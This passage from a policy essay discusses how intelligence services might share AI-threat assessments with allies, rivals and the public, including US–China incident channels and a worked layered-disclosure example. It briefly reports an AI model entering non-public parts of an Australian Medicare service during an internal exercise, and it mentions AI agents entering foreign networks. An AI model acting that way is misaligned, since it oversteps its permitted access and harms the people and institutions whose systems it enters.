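The Ukraine case is most comparable to AI where outsiders can check the claim. Commercial satellite pictures showed the Russian troops, and independent testers can examine a downloadable model. But secrets about an invasion lose most of their value once it begins, whereas a method for making a model dangerous can remain useful for as long as copies of the model exist. The case therefore supports publishing judgements about AI quickly, but gives little support for publishing test methods.

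### When the public needs an assessment

Most people who have to act on AI threats can read only what governments publish, such as the UK's 2023 assessment. Publication also lets outside experts point out mistakes.

However, ministers may publish only the judgements that support their policy, which can mislead the public even if each published sentence is accurate. Answering the same questions in every edition would also help with this, because readers would notice if one were dropped. An independent reviewer could also compare the public version with the secret one and report whether they support the same conclusion.

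When a service publishes and how much detail it includes can matter more than whether it publishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one gang has learned to exploit a software flaw with AI and attacks ten hospitals a week. If the service stays silent, the software's maker will take 20 weeks to find and fix the flaw, allowing 200 attacks. If the service publishes the full method at once, 15 gangs will use it at the same rate for the two weeks hospitals need to protect themselves, making 300 attacks.

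A third option is to tell the maker privately and publish only a warning once the fix is ready. If the fix takes four weeks and hospitals need another week to install it, the original gang makes 50 attacks in that time. The total could be higher because other criminals may study the fix to find the flaw, but the example shows why disclosure in stages can be better than either secrecy or full disclosure.

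### Where US–China exchanges stand

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks, but neither government has announced that it will share intelligence assessments. They agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, and the two sides proposed a way to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

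China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue between China and the US took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The link to trade talks may help the dialogue survive military disputes, but it also exposes the dialogue to arguments over tariffs and chips.

The leaders approved the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month. The White House called AI "super intelligence", or "SI", and said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), the English report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter because one government might think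 "super intelligence" excludes an incident with an ordinary model.

Officials have not publicly settled who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. It also quotes Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, who suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

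OpenAI's incidents show how hard it will be to set a threshold. In June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia's government did not learn of this until September, according to the magazine Information Age. If a similar model entered a Chinese ministry, Beijing would need to know within hours that no American agency had ordered it. The channel would work only if companies told their own governments at least as quickly.

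Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions, so the scope of the agreement is unclear. Neither government has explained how the other could check compliance.

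Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. The two governments had planned another round of the AI dialogue for November, but as of 17 November they had not announced a date. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

No alert is publicly known to have passed through the incident channel, so it is too early to call it a success or a failure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sensibly argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two governments should practise before an emergency. An exercise based on an invented incident would expose disagreements about thresholds without revealing any intelligence.

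### Open scientific assessments

Governments that distrust one another's intelligence can sometimes use a public scientific report instead. The two main ones are the International AI Safety Report, which began with Britain's 2023 summit, and the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

| | Intelligence assessment | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
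|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Government analysts | Independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Evidence | Secret and open sources | Published research and other open evidence | Open evidence and consultations, on non-military subjects |
| Uncertainty | Usually a probability term and a confidence rating | Explains where and why experts disagree | Separates what has happened from possible futures |
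| Role of governments | Commission it and decide who reads it | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members but do not approve the findings |

The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*. China nominated an adviser. The United States took part in the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026, according to Time magazine. American experts still contributed, so the government's withdrawal had more to do with politics than with the evidence.

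The United States also opposed the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act.

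In September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the panel published a brief on it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. This is a fair description of deep uncertainty, but nobody can later check whether it was right. The accompanying press release was much more dramatic, claiming that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

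Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that the report does not make clear how the panel understands and secures it. The UN says that members serve in a personal capacity and that it does not review or approve their findings.

Because the AI panel does not need governments' approval, it can publish faster and more bluntly, but any government can ignore it. People often compare it with the UN's climate panel, as the United Nations University (2025) observes, but governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and encourages cautious wording, though it makes the conclusions harder for those governments to disown.

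Open reports are a good source for what released models can do, because readers in Beijing and Washington can follow the same references. They are much weaker on what a hostile service intends or what an unreleased model can do, and the UN panel's remit excludes military AI. The two reports also don't independently confirm each other, since Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and both draw on much of the same research.

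If an open report already supports a judgement, an intelligence service can cite the report to a rival without exposing a source or asking the rival to trust the service's word. It needs to disclose secret evidence only where the open report is insufficient.

### One finding, divided into layers

Deciding whether to share an assessment becomes easier if the service splits it into parts. In an invented example, British testers find that a Chinese model, which anyone can download, can break into a common brand of hospital backup software after someone retrains it for a few hundred pounds. It succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts. A secret source reports that a ransomware gang already has a retrained copy.

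Analysts judge with moderate confidence that criminals are likely (55% to 75%) to use such a model against hospitals within six months. The service tells the software's maker about the flaw on the first day, and the maker needs four weeks to prepare a fix. The service then divides the rest as follows.

| Layer | Close allies | Other governments | Rivals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | At once, in full | At once, without naming the software or gang | On the day of the fix, hours before publication | On the day of the fix |
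| Confidence | Rating and full explanation | Rating and short explanation | Same as the public | Rating and short explanation |
| Indicators | All | Those visible to hospitals | Same as the public | Those visible to hospitals, on the day of the fix |
| Test method | Full method, for institutes that can protect it | Description only | Description, then a safe way to check the flaw | Description only, on the day of the fix |
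| Raw results | Logs for testers repeating the work, score for others | Score only | Score only, on the day of the fix | Score only, on the day of the fix |
| Source | Code number and any doubts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The service shares its judgement with allies because their hospitals use the same software and can start making extra offline backups. Other governments can give the same advice without knowing which product is vulnerable, which limits the damage if one of them leaks. China's hospitals are also at risk, and a private warning might stop Beijing from blaming a foreign state for the gang's attacks. But Chinese intelligence could use the flaw against British hospitals, so the service waits to warn Beijing until those hospitals can install the fix. The public needs the judgement at that point too, because hospital managers have to act on it.

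The published judgement must not lead the gang to the source. The service can write that it draws on "tests and other reporting", a phrase that could cover an informant, a company's logs or a police investigation. It should also check that the timing does not point to a recent private conversation.

Every audience eventually gets the confidence rating. Allies also learn that the claim about the gang rests on one source, so that they can look for another. Sharing that detail more widely would expose a gap in coverage and warn the gang that someone had informed on it. The service can instead tell other governments, rivals and the public that the test evidence is good but there is less evidence about which criminals have the model.

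**Indicators.** Hospitals anywhere can watch for a burst of failed log-ins followed by the deletion of old backups, so the service shares that indicator with every audience, though rivals and the public receive it only together with the fix. The service tells only allies that the gang buys passwords on a particular forum, because allies may be able to watch the forum too and the gang would move if it learned the forum was being watched.

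**Test method.** The retraining instructions are the most dangerous part of the assessment. An allied institute needs them to repeat the test, but a health ministry does not. Other governments and the public get enough to interpret the result, including the model version, the number of attempts and whether anyone was defending the network. Chinese officials may suspect Britain of disparaging a Chinese product. Once most hospitals have installed the fix, the service therefore gives those officials a way to confirm the flaw without retraining the model.

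The raw logs contain a working attack, so they go only to allied testers who are checking the finding. The score, 7 successes in 10 attempts, reveals little about how the attack works, and every audience can use it to judge the evidence. The service should add that, with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

No other government needs to know who the informant is to protect a hospital. Allies get the informant's permanent code number and any doubts about the person's reliability. Rivals, other governments and the public get no information about the informant, because even a vague description could put that person in danger.

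If the gang attacks before the fix is ready, the service should immediately publish the judgement and the hospital indicators. Waiting would protect very little by then, because the most dangerous users would already have the method.

The decision would also change if the model were an unreleased American one. Chinese hospitals would be in less danger because criminals could not download it, and Beijing could learn from the score how far ahead the Americans were. Washington would therefore have good reason to withhold the score. But if somebody stole the weights or the model's agents entered Chinese networks, Washington should warn Beijing at once about what had escaped and how to recognise it. It could still keep the score and the test method secret.
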